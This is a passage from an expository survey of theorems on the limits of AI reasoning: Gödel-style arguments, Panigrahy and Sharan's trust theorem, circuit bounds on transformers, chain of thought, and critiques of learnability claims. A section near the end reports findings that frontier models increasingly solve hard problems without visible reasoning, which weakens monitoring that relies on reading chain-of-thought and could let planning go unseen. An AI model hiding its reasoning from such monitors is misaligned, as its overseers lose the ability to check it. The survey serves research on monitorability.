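Landgrebe and Smith also set out the main physical objection to their view. The brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system. A computer could therefore, in principle, do whatever a brain does.

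They reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could obtain. They add that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible history. But they accept that a complex system may be computable once someone has the right equations and starting state. Their thesis is therefore about which models people can obtain, and it does not follow from Gödel's or Turing's theorems.

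A machine also does not need to copy a brain to match its abilities. Chess programs defeat world champions without modeling their brains. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who hold that the brain can respond well to situations it has not been prepared for. So at least one physical system does this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, and the lack of such a model cannot by itself prevent another system from doing the same.

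They also predict that models will not cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Six weeks later, Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, as Aaronson recounts, came from Anthropic's models. No such proof had existed for the models to train on. This counts heavily against the prediction, but it does not refute their whole thesis, because mathematics is more stable than social life.

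### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a conditional result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which they presented at the computer science conference FORC in 2026. They do not try to show that people can outdo every AI system. They define three properties for systems that may either answer a question or reply "don't know".

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. If it makes random choices, it must have no chance of giving one.
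- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests or both.
- A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Suppose an AI system A judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A always responds and makes no random choices. We write a program Q, similar to Charlesworth's program D, with the following instructions.

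1. Run A on the question "Does Q always stop?"
2. If A answers yes, loop forever.
3. If A answers anything else, stop.

If A answered "yes", Q would loop forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes", so Q stops. The answer "no" would also be wrong, so A must answer "don't know". Anyone who assumes A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that Q stops.

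The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes never respond. For these, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that checks a record of A's work instead of running A. Its input is a program P and a record of A judging P. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P always stops, the new program runs P on that same input and outputs the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, P stops whenever the new program runs it, so the new program always stops too. Suppose A reached this correct verdict about the new program. Given itself and the record of that run as input, the new program would run itself on the same input, so its output would have to equal that same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So A cannot give the right answer, whatever random choices it makes.

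A similar proof works for other questions about what programs do, such as whether they ever enter a harmful state. For that question, the program behaves harmfully only if A classifies it as harmless, much like the program in Pérez-Acle's proof about gatekeepers.

### A version with a time limit

The theorem also has a version for the decidable problem of whether a program stops within T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program R that runs A on the question "Will R stop within T steps?" R stops if A answers no and loops forever if A gives any other answer.

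A quick "no" would be wrong, because R would then stop before the deadline. "Yes" would also be wrong, because R would loop. An accurate A must therefore reply "don't know" unless it runs for more than T − c steps, where c is the small, fixed number of steps that R needs in addition to running A. After that, A can correctly answer "no", because R no longer has time to stop before the deadline. If T is a trillion and c is 100, A has to run for more than 999,999,999,900 steps before it can give that answer.

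A person who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that R will not stop within T steps, however large T is. This version does not depend on infinite memory or an infinite family of cases, so we cannot dismiss it by pointing out that real computers are finite.

### A version for calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a weaker condition that they call calibration. Suppose A makes random choices and answers "halts" about some program with probability p, where p is above zero. The program's probability of halting must then be within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt".

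This time the program runs A on itself repeatedly to estimate whether A answers "halts" more or less than half the time. If more, the program loops forever, and if less, it halts. If A answers "halts" 70 percent of the time, the program loops in at least 99 percent of cases, so 70 percent is far too high. If A answers "halts" 30 percent of the time, the program halts in at least 99 percent of cases, so 30 percent is far too low. At exactly 50 percent, the program usually cannot determine whether A is above or below one half, and it halts at most 10 percent of the time. A calibrated A can therefore never answer "halts", although the program then halts with a probability of at least 99 percent.

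(Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always reply "don't know". Their definition is looser than that, because it would also allow A to answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.)

Calibration is ordinarily measured as an average over many questions, but this condition must hold for every program separately. A model could be badly wrong about this one program and still be well calibrated on the questions people ask it.

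### Where the person's advantage comes from

The proof does not prevent A from establishing "if A is accurate, then Q stops". The person can conclude that Q stops only by assuming that A is accurate. Lucas similarly needed to assume that his opponent's machine was consistent, but Panigrahy and Sharan state their assumption openly, as part of their definition of trust.

A second AI system can make the same assumption. If we give a system B the text of Q and tell it to assume that A is accurate, B can repeat the argument and answer that Q stops. B could even use the same network as A, with one extra sentence in its context. It would still be a different deployed system, which Q does not run. We could write another program for which B fails to answer correctly, but a third system could answer correctly for that program.

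People can be in A's position too. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and a device prompts her to say whether its lamp is about to light. It keeps the lamp off if she says yes and lights it otherwise. Alice cannot say yes, because that would make her answer false. Bob trusts Alice, so he can work out that the lamp will light and say so. Alice may also know this, but she cannot tell the device. She therefore fails the definition of "human-level", because Bob can solve a case that she cannot.

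The person's conclusion also depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If A mistakenly answers that Q stops, Q loops forever, and the person who trusted A is wrong too. Ordinary language models do not meet the definition of accuracy, because random sampling leaves some chance of a wrong answer unless the sampling program discards unlikely tokens. A system that answers only when a sound checker has accepted a proof could meet the definition, but it would reply "don't know" more often.

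Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst-case results, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more tentatively, that programs which call an AI system about themselves may become plausible as systems grow more general. Such a program is easy to write, because ordinary software already sends questions to language models over the internet. Q would need only a few lines and would not have to contain A's weights.

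They also consider what happens if developers train a new version of A to solve Q. The new version can succeed, but we can then write a new program that runs this version and does the opposite of its answer. Each version therefore fails on some program, but no single program makes every version fail.

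## What has been proved about neural networks themselves?

The theorems discussed so far apply to any algorithm. Computer scientists have also proved limits on the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. These proofs start from the network's layers and arithmetic, so nobody has to argue that the network is a formal system. They apply to a real transformer as long as it is close enough to the idealised one in the proof.

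### One pass through a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input, and each layer updates all the lists in two stages. In the first, called attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with the largest weights on those most relevant to it. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the second stage, a small network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the scores for possible next tokens.

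A layer processes all positions in parallel, so no position can use a result that another is still computing in the same layer. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of steps can be when each step depends on the one before. A network with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of computation whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million, though a longer prompt adds work to each round.

Suppose five boxes hold five different items, and a prompt lists instructions such as "swap boxes 2 and 5". The task is to find where each item ends up. Following 1,000 instructions in order takes 1,000 steps, ten times the number of layers. But two swaps in a row equal one rearrangement of the boxes, so we can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, all at once. This turns 1,000 instructions into 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million instructions take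 20 rounds.

The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed, so even this shortcut would fail on a long enough list. Nobody knows whether a better method could handle every length in a fixed number of rounds, and many of the conclusions about transformers depend on the answer.

### Threshold circuits

Theorists study such questions with circuits, which are diagrams of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each threshold gate has a fixed number k and, depending on the gate, outputs 1 either when at least k of its inputs are 1 or when at most k are. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve if the depth is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that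 length.

One problem in TC0 is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. For each odd number k, one gate tests whether at least k of the bits are 1, another tests whether at most k are, and a third tests whether both are true. A final gate outputs 1 if both are true for any odd k. For 1,000 bits this takes 1,501 gates, but the depth is three for strings of any length.

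In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for a value to point to any position in the input but not to store a long input whole. Earlier proofs that transformers are as powerful as Turing machines relied on unlimited precision. Real networks use a fixed precision of 32 bits or fewer, which is even more restrictive on long inputs. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the bound to much higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

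The bound also concerns "uniform" circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so each input length needs its own circuit. Uniformity requires that one algorithm, using very little memory, construct the circuits for all lengths. Without this requirement, the circuits could solve undecidable problems, because the circuit for length n could have the answer to "Does program n halt?" built in.

To show that a transformer cannot solve a problem in one pass, we also need to know that the problem is outside TC0, which is usually unproved. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that the five-box problem is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems solved by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing shortcut. If TC0 and NC1 were the same class, fixed-depth circuits could solve the five-box problem at every length. Most researchers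 believe that the classes differ, but no one has proved it, so *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) states its result about transformers and the five-box problem with the condition "unless TC0 = NC1".

Merrill and Sabharwal list several harder problems that transformers cannot solve in one pass if TC0 is smaller than P, including a basic form of reasoning with if-then rules. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P either, but it is plausible, because otherwise a fixed number of parallel rounds could replace every efficient step-by-step computation.

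Even with the assumption, the bound describes what happens as inputs get longer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that theorists treat transformers as if they could read inputs of any length, although real context windows have a maximum. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer might easily solve small cases of a problem outside TC0. A transformer with 100 layers has enough of them to run the pairing shortcut on a million swaps, even if each round takes several layers. The bound therefore does not show that such a network must fail on any prompt that fits in its context window.

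### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal's bound does not cover a model that reads its own output, as language models do when they write out intermediate steps. Each new token passes through all the layers again and can build on the tokens before it. With 100 layers, 1,000 written tokens allow a chain of up to 100,000 dependent steps. For the five boxes, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each step requires only the last arrangement and the next instruction.

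In a follow-up paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the number of chain-of-thought steps affects what a transformer can compute.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Only problems that need very little memory, proportional to log n |
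| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five boxes, but nothing that needs more memory than roughly the length of the input |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

A few written steps therefore add little, but a number proportional to the input length makes a large difference. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, in effect by computing the gates one at a time and writing down each value. With unlimited steps and an external memory, as in Schuurmans's construction, a transformer can simulate a universal machine.

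Another way to lengthen the chain is to run the same layers several times before producing a token, a design called a looped transformer. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that the same number of written steps would allow. Its intermediate results are lists of numbers, which people cannot read the way they read text.

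### A bound with no unproved assumption

Some limits on transformers do not depend on unproved conjectures about circuit classes. Suppose a user gives a transformer a list of the author of each report in a company and the manager of each employee, then asks who manages the author of report 37. Answering requires composing two functions, because the result of the first lookup is the input to the second.

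*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved that a single transformer layer cannot reliably answer questions such as "Who manages the author of report 37?" when the tables it must look up are large. The final position has to collect information about managers before the author is known, so it needs a summary that works for every possible author. A table of 1,000 employees, any of whom could manage any other, contains about 10,000 bits. If the layer can pass on fewer bits, two different tables must sometimes produce the same summary, and the model then gives a wrong answer for at least one of them. A second layer solves this problem because the network can find the author in the first layer and the manager in the second.

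Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to any fixed number of layers. For every number L, they constructed a chain of L lookups, where each lookup after the first uses the previous result and an extra number from the end of the prompt. A small transformer with L + 1 layers can do this task, but one with L layers can do it only if it is far larger. The proof works by counting how much information can pass between parts of the prompt, given that no token can draw on a later one. They also proved that a transformer with one layer can do the task if it writes L steps. This was the first proof, without unproved assumptions, that writing steps gives an advantage.

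However, the theorem covers only enormous prompts. It applies when H × d × p is at most n^(1/16^L), where H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), d is how many numbers each head uses, p is the bits per number, L is the number of layers and n is the prompt length in tokens. With 100 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, H × d × p is 204,800. The prompt must then be at least 204,800^16 tokens long, or about 10^85, for a one-layer network, and about 10^1360 for a two-layer network. The theorem proves that depth and written steps matter, but it does not identify a prompt on which any existing model must fail.

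The extra numbers also make the task harder than an ordinary chain of lookups. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that it is still open whether a similar bound holds when each lookup depends only on the previous result. In its experiments, models learned to follow such chains in one pass, but they needed a lot of training data, and longer chains required more layers.

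### What trained models learn

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them. Parity, for example, needs only a shallow circuit but is hard to learn. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a model gains almost nothing from a rule that uses only some of the bits.

*PermuFormer* (2026) found a related pattern in a transformer trained on rearrangements of numbered items. Simple statistical tests could detect the number of out-of-order pairs in the model's first internal representation of the prompt, but they could detect whether that number was odd or even only after the model had generated some intermediate tokens. The information may have been present earlier in a form that these tests could not detect.

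More failures of this kind appear on longer inputs. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), models that learned to add numbers of one to eight digits were less accurate on longer numbers. On parity, models that were all perfect at the training lengths differed in how well they did on longer strings. Addition and parity are both in TC0, so the circuit bound cannot explain these failures.

Several experiments use the five-box problem, which theorists call state tracking on S5. The boxes have 120 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 0.83 percent of the time. In the version with swaps, the usual protocol trains models on at most 32 moves, according to *PAR* (2026).

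| Model | Number of instructions | Share of sequences correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, swaps only | 256 | 0.85% | *Recurrent Looped Transformer* |
| Looped transformer, swaps only | 256 | 97.3% | *Recurrent Looped Transformer* |
| Ordinary transformers with 2 and 6 layers | 40, within the training range | At most 14.4% | *The Lagrangian Brain* |
| Looped transformer, one loop per instruction | 40, within the training range | 68.2% | *The Lagrangian Brain* |
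| The same looped transformer | 1,000 | 0.0% | *The Lagrangian Brain* |

The ordinary transformers did badly, as the theory predicts, but limited depth may not be the reason. Six rounds of the pairing shortcut are enough for 64 instructions, so a transformer with six layers may have had enough depth for 40. The looped transformer had one loop for each of the 1,000 instructions, which is enough to follow them in order, but it still got every sequence wrong. In that case, training had not produced a rule that works at every length.

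*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests why. It found that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. A model that learns this way has no method for lengths it has not seen, whereas a model that had learned how to apply one instruction to the current arrangement could go on applying instructions indefinitely.

Written steps help here too. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers*, small transformers that had to answer without writing out steps were right about 20 percent of the time on a similar problem with five possible answers, no better than guessing. But all these models were small and learned only one task, so their accuracies are a poor guide to what a frontier model can do. The accuracies also depend on the training methods used, whereas separate theorems cover what learning can achieve in principle.

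### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the number of operations in one pass. For an input of N tokens, they put this number at roughly N² × d, where d is the length of the list of numbers at each position. They argue that a language model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than this, and that an agent built on the model can neither do such a task nor check it. According to their theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, for some n smaller than N, the model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate".

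One pass through a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for a prompt of a given length. In one test, a Llama model with three billion weights performed the same 109 billion operations on every prompt of 17 tokens, however hard the question was.

Their proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which says that for any time limit, some problems take longer to solve. This doesn't show that every task in their theorem is such a problem. One of their examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the standard method. But the two matrices have 2n² entries, so the length N of a prompt that lists them is at least 2n² tokens. With n = 100, the task takes a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million even before we multiply by d.

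They make a more serious error by comparing the whole task with the computation available for a single token. The product of those two matrices has 10,000 entries, and the model runs at least once for each of them. Another of their examples is listing every string of k tokens from a given set. With two tokens and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, and writing them all takes 10,240 tokens and as many passes. They also claim that a model cannot work out how many such strings there are, but the number is 2^10, which can be calculated without listing the strings.

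Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each step still does the same limited amount of computation. But the results on written steps show that the computation adds up across steps, and that enough correct steps can solve any problem in P, including problems that take n³ or n^10 operations. Their second reason, that models have too few tokens for some tasks, is a real constraint. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, too many for a typical reply. An agent with a programming tool can get around this by writing a few lines of code that print the moves.

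The claim about checking is also weaker when an agent can use tools. Sikka and Sikka consider a salesperson's route through 20 cities and say that confirming it is the shortest requires comparing it with about 10^17 others. A standard exact method, published in 1962, needs only about 400 million operations, which an agent could run on a laptop in seconds. With many more cities, the worst cases become infeasible, as far as anyone knows, but they are equally infeasible for human programmers. Other tasks, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, are much easier to check than to do.

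Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model, and they mention composite systems as a way to reduce the problem. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the task properly, so correct answers would not count against their theorem. Their argument establishes only that a model with a fixed number of tokens and no tools cannot perform more operations than those tokens allow, which is also true of any computer with a time limit.

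### Hard problems without written steps

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Ifeng Tech's *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Evade Monitoring?* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures. Without writing out steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

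*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It estimated that Astra, when told to give its final answer immediately, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. This estimate is rough because Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the tests, so the analysis had to add imaginary harder tests that Astra would fail. For an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length was only about a minute and a half.

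Astra answered 77 percent of the competition mathematics questions correctly, compared with 39 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5. It made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, where GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent. But it solved only 31 percent of the sudoku puzzles and 15 percent of the similar KenKen puzzles.

These results are consistent with the circuit bound, which limits what a network can solve as a problem grows. A contest problem is short, and a chain of ten lookups needs far fewer rounds than a network with 100 layers provides. The time a person needs is also not a good measure of how many steps must be done in sequence, because a student tries approaches one at a time, while a network can work on many in parallel.

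A test with meaningless extra text supports this explanation. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, and they do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because the model processes them all in one pass. They only add positions at which the model can compute in parallel, so it must be able to do part of the work on these problems that way.

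A newer model may also have more depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes press reports that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A network that always loops the same number of times still has a fixed depth, so the bound still applies. It would stop applying only if the number of loops grew with the input.

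Depth is probably not the whole explanation. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied models at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* and found that reasoning without written steps improves as a model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. On this evidence, ordinary training progress will keep increasing what models can do in one pass, even if developers avoid loops.

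This matters for safety because developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The circuit bound offers little reassurance, because although it implies that a fixed network needs written steps for some tasks if they are long enough, nobody has shown that planning something harmful is one of those tasks.

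## Do theorems about learning rule out human-level reasoning?

A network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds, so a theorem could limit training but not what the network can represent. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to give such a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that nobody can feasibly build a system with human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning, and that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

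### Learning human behaviour from examples

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" presents a thought experiment about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The formal version of Ingenia's task is called AI-by-Learning.

- A situation is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is another string of bits. For each situation, some of the possible behaviours are ones that people might show.
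- Ingenia receives samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, and a size limit K.
- The task is to find a program of at most K bits that picks a human behaviour noticeably more often than random choice would.

"Noticeably" means by at least 1/n^d for some fixed number d, once n is large. Ingenia's probability of success only has to meet the same standard. Suppose each situation allows two behaviours, only one of them human, and that n = 1,000 and d = 1. The program then has to be right only 50.1 percent of the time, and only one training run in 1,000 has to produce such a program.

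The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive a size limit k and samples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit. The problem is to determine which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the single bit correctly, or no program within that size limit does meaningfully better than a coin toss, however long it runs.

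Van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient method M for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were examples of human behaviour, with K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

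If no program of that size can beat chance, M cannot produce one that does. If a perfect program exists, M will eventually produce a program that beats chance, because any method for AI-by-Learning must do so.

A theorem in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) shows that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a yes answer in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Hirahara's proof uses random choices, so concluding that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable requires assuming that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

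### Which distribution does the method have to learn?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024; published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in the first step of the reduction. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, just as a good method for learning French might be useless for breaking codes. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method learns every such distribution.

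Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection. The rest of the proof would stay the same, so it would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have been good at it since 2012. The same proof would rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial.

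Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. But the formal task is also harder in one way, because it requires a method that works on every distribution in a huge class. Without comparing the two effects, we can't infer that the real task is at least as hard as the formal one.

Guerzhoy considers the defence that the proof allows only distributions that a program can sample efficiently, a restriction he says van Rooij has also emphasised. Many of these distributions still have nothing to do with people, whose behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random strings of letters.

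*Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news release about a later article by van Rooij and Guest, quotes van Rooij repeating the claim that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The release does not address Guerzhoy's objection, and van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to it.

### The size limit

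Hirahara's theorem is a poor fit for large networks for another reason. In the hard cases, the correct answer depends on whether an odd number of certain bits, such as bits 3, 8 and 20, are 1. Hirahara notes that a rule matching the samples is easy to find with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations. It is hard to determine whether a much shorter program can express such a rule.

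A program can store any rule of this kind in about n bits, using one bit per position to mark whether that position counts. So if K is slightly larger than n, Ingenia can learn all of Hirahara's hard cases quickly. They are hard only when the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. The weights of a large network can take up tens of thousands of times as many bits as the longest prompt it can read, so real engineers work with values of K far above the range in which this proof works.

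The size limit isn't needed if we assume instead that modern cryptography is secure. As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recounts, Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that cryptography implies limits on learning. A pseudorandom function is a fast program with a secret key, whose outputs no efficient method can tell apart from random ones. No efficient learner can predict these outputs, however large a program it uses. Under this assumption, then, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. This supports the general result that Guerzhoy says van Rooij and colleagues proved, but it still isn't about human behaviour.

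### Can the proof be repaired?

One could try to show that human behaviour includes functions of this kind by pointing out that people can encrypt messages, and that nobody can learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy replies that if the training data leave out the secret key, failure is guaranteed but uninteresting. Other people can't predict the text either, and a system can encrypt messages as people do, with its own key. Learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps of a calculation or a program that performs it. It is also unclear whether people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, given how little they can hold in memory.

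A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the "no free lunch" theorems among the field's impossibility results. They imply that no learning method is better than the others on average across all possible problems, but one method can be far better on a particular kind of problem. Convolutional networks, for example, learn images well partly because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable bias for human-level AI, but he knows of no proof that finding one is impossible.

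Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that building separate models of language, reasoning and perception would not avoid their theorem, because combining the models would solve the intractable problem. This argument depends on the original theorem, so it has the same gap.

### Performance above chance

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems fail even the low standard in their theorem, and that people who find these systems human-like have not tested them critically enough. If 100 of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary would continue a text naturally, random choice picks one of them 0.1 percent of the time. Current language models do far better than this on ordinary text. Stricter tests can reveal many differences between models and people, but they cannot bring this result down to chance.

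The formal task, AI-by-Learning, also measures how closely a system resembles people rather than how able it is. If a system solved a problem no person could solve, its answer would count as a failure because it would not be among the behaviours people might show. Chess programs beat the best human players partly by finding moves that few people would consider. Even a valid proof that human-like behaviour is unlearnable would leave open whether a system could learn to reason as well as people, or better, in a different way.

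### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

Other theorems show that training fails on some problems no matter how long it runs. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that for some problems an accurate and stable neural network exists but no algorithm can produce it. A network is stable if its output changes little when its input changes slightly. In its announcement, the University of Cambridge traced the result back to Turing and Gödel.

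The problems come from scientific computing, which includes tasks such as reconstructing an image from a limited number of measurements. The training algorithm can obtain its data to any precision it requests, but never exactly. For every whole number K above 2, there are problems with all of these properties:

- No algorithm has a better than even chance of computing a network that is correct to K digits.
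- Some algorithm computes a network correct to K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- Some algorithm computes a network correct to K − 2 digits from a limited amount of data.

A shopping problem shows how inexact data can make a correct answer impossible to compute. An algorithm has to find the cheapest way to buy one kilogram of flour from two shops, and it can read each price to any finite number of decimal places. If the prices are equal, every way of dividing the purchase is correct, so the algorithm has to stop reading at some point and answer. If it stops after 50 places, it would give the same answer if one shop were cheaper only in the 60th place, when the only correct answer is to buy everything there. Whatever division it chooses, making one of the shops slightly cheaper would make that answer wrong by at least half a kilogram. Each pair of prices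 has a correct answer, which a network could output, but no algorithm finds one for every pair. Choosing a shop by tossing a coin would be right at least half the time.

The mistake in this example costs the buyer almost nothing, though a wrong digit might matter more in medical imaging. But the theorem does not carry over easily to a language model's reasoning. A computer stores the training tokens exactly, so the algorithm does not face the uncertainty about its data that the proof depends on. Also, nobody has defined human-level reasoning as a numerical answer that must be correct to K digits.

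The Cambridge announcement begins with the much broader claim that a mathematical paradox places inherent limits on AI in general. It later says that algorithms can compute stable and accurate networks in specific cases, and that the researchers want to work out which cases these are. That classification would be more useful to an engineer than knowing only that some problems are impossible.

### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

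In 2019 Shai Ben-David and four colleagues showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot determine whether a certain learning problem is learnable. In this problem, an unknown probability distribution puts all its weight on finitely many points between 0 and 1. A learner sees random samples and must name a finite set of points that contains nearly all the weight. The problem is learnable if some fixed number of samples is enough for every such distribution.

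The problem is easy with whole numbers instead of points between 0 and 1. The learner finds the largest number drawn so far, N, and chooses the set of all whole numbers from 1 to N. The next draw is larger than all m earlier ones with a probability of at most 1/(m + 1), so after 99 draws the set misses at most 1 percent of the weight on average.

This method fails for points between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number. But if the continuum hypothesis is true, a similar method works with a different ordering of the real numbers, using two of the sample points instead of one. More generally, the problem is learnable exactly when only finitely many infinite sizes lie between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. The standard axioms do not settle whether this is so.

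The independence comes from combining an infinite set of possible points with a very permissive definition of a learner. Ben-David and colleagues counted any function from samples to finite sets as a learner, whether or not an algorithm can compute it. A computer that stores each point in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 points, so a learner could output all of them without seeing any samples. Such a learner would be useless in practice, but it removes any dependence on the continuum hypothesis. The result is a reason to be careful with definitions of learnability that ignore computation, but it does not identify anything a real network cannot learn.

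### Which arguments are about learning?

Many objections to language models resemble these theorems but have no proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts these objections by what they would imply about human-level language.

| Type | Claim | One of Guerzhoy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No algorithm can produce human-level language | Arguments from Gödel's theorems |
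| Intractable | An algorithm exists but would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires working out which facts are relevant, which is intractable in general |
| Unlearnable | An efficient algorithm exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues |
| Unrepresentable | Language models lack the capacity for it, whatever their training | The comparison of models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch together familiar phrases |
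| Category error | Producing human-level language is not a computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning |

For the first two types, Guerzhoy distinguishes the claim that human-level language is out of reach from the weaker claim that it may be out of reach, because only the stronger claim needs a proof.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are really about learnability. In 2022, for example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works. Large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so Guerzhoy interprets this as a claim that language models cannot learn such a model from text.

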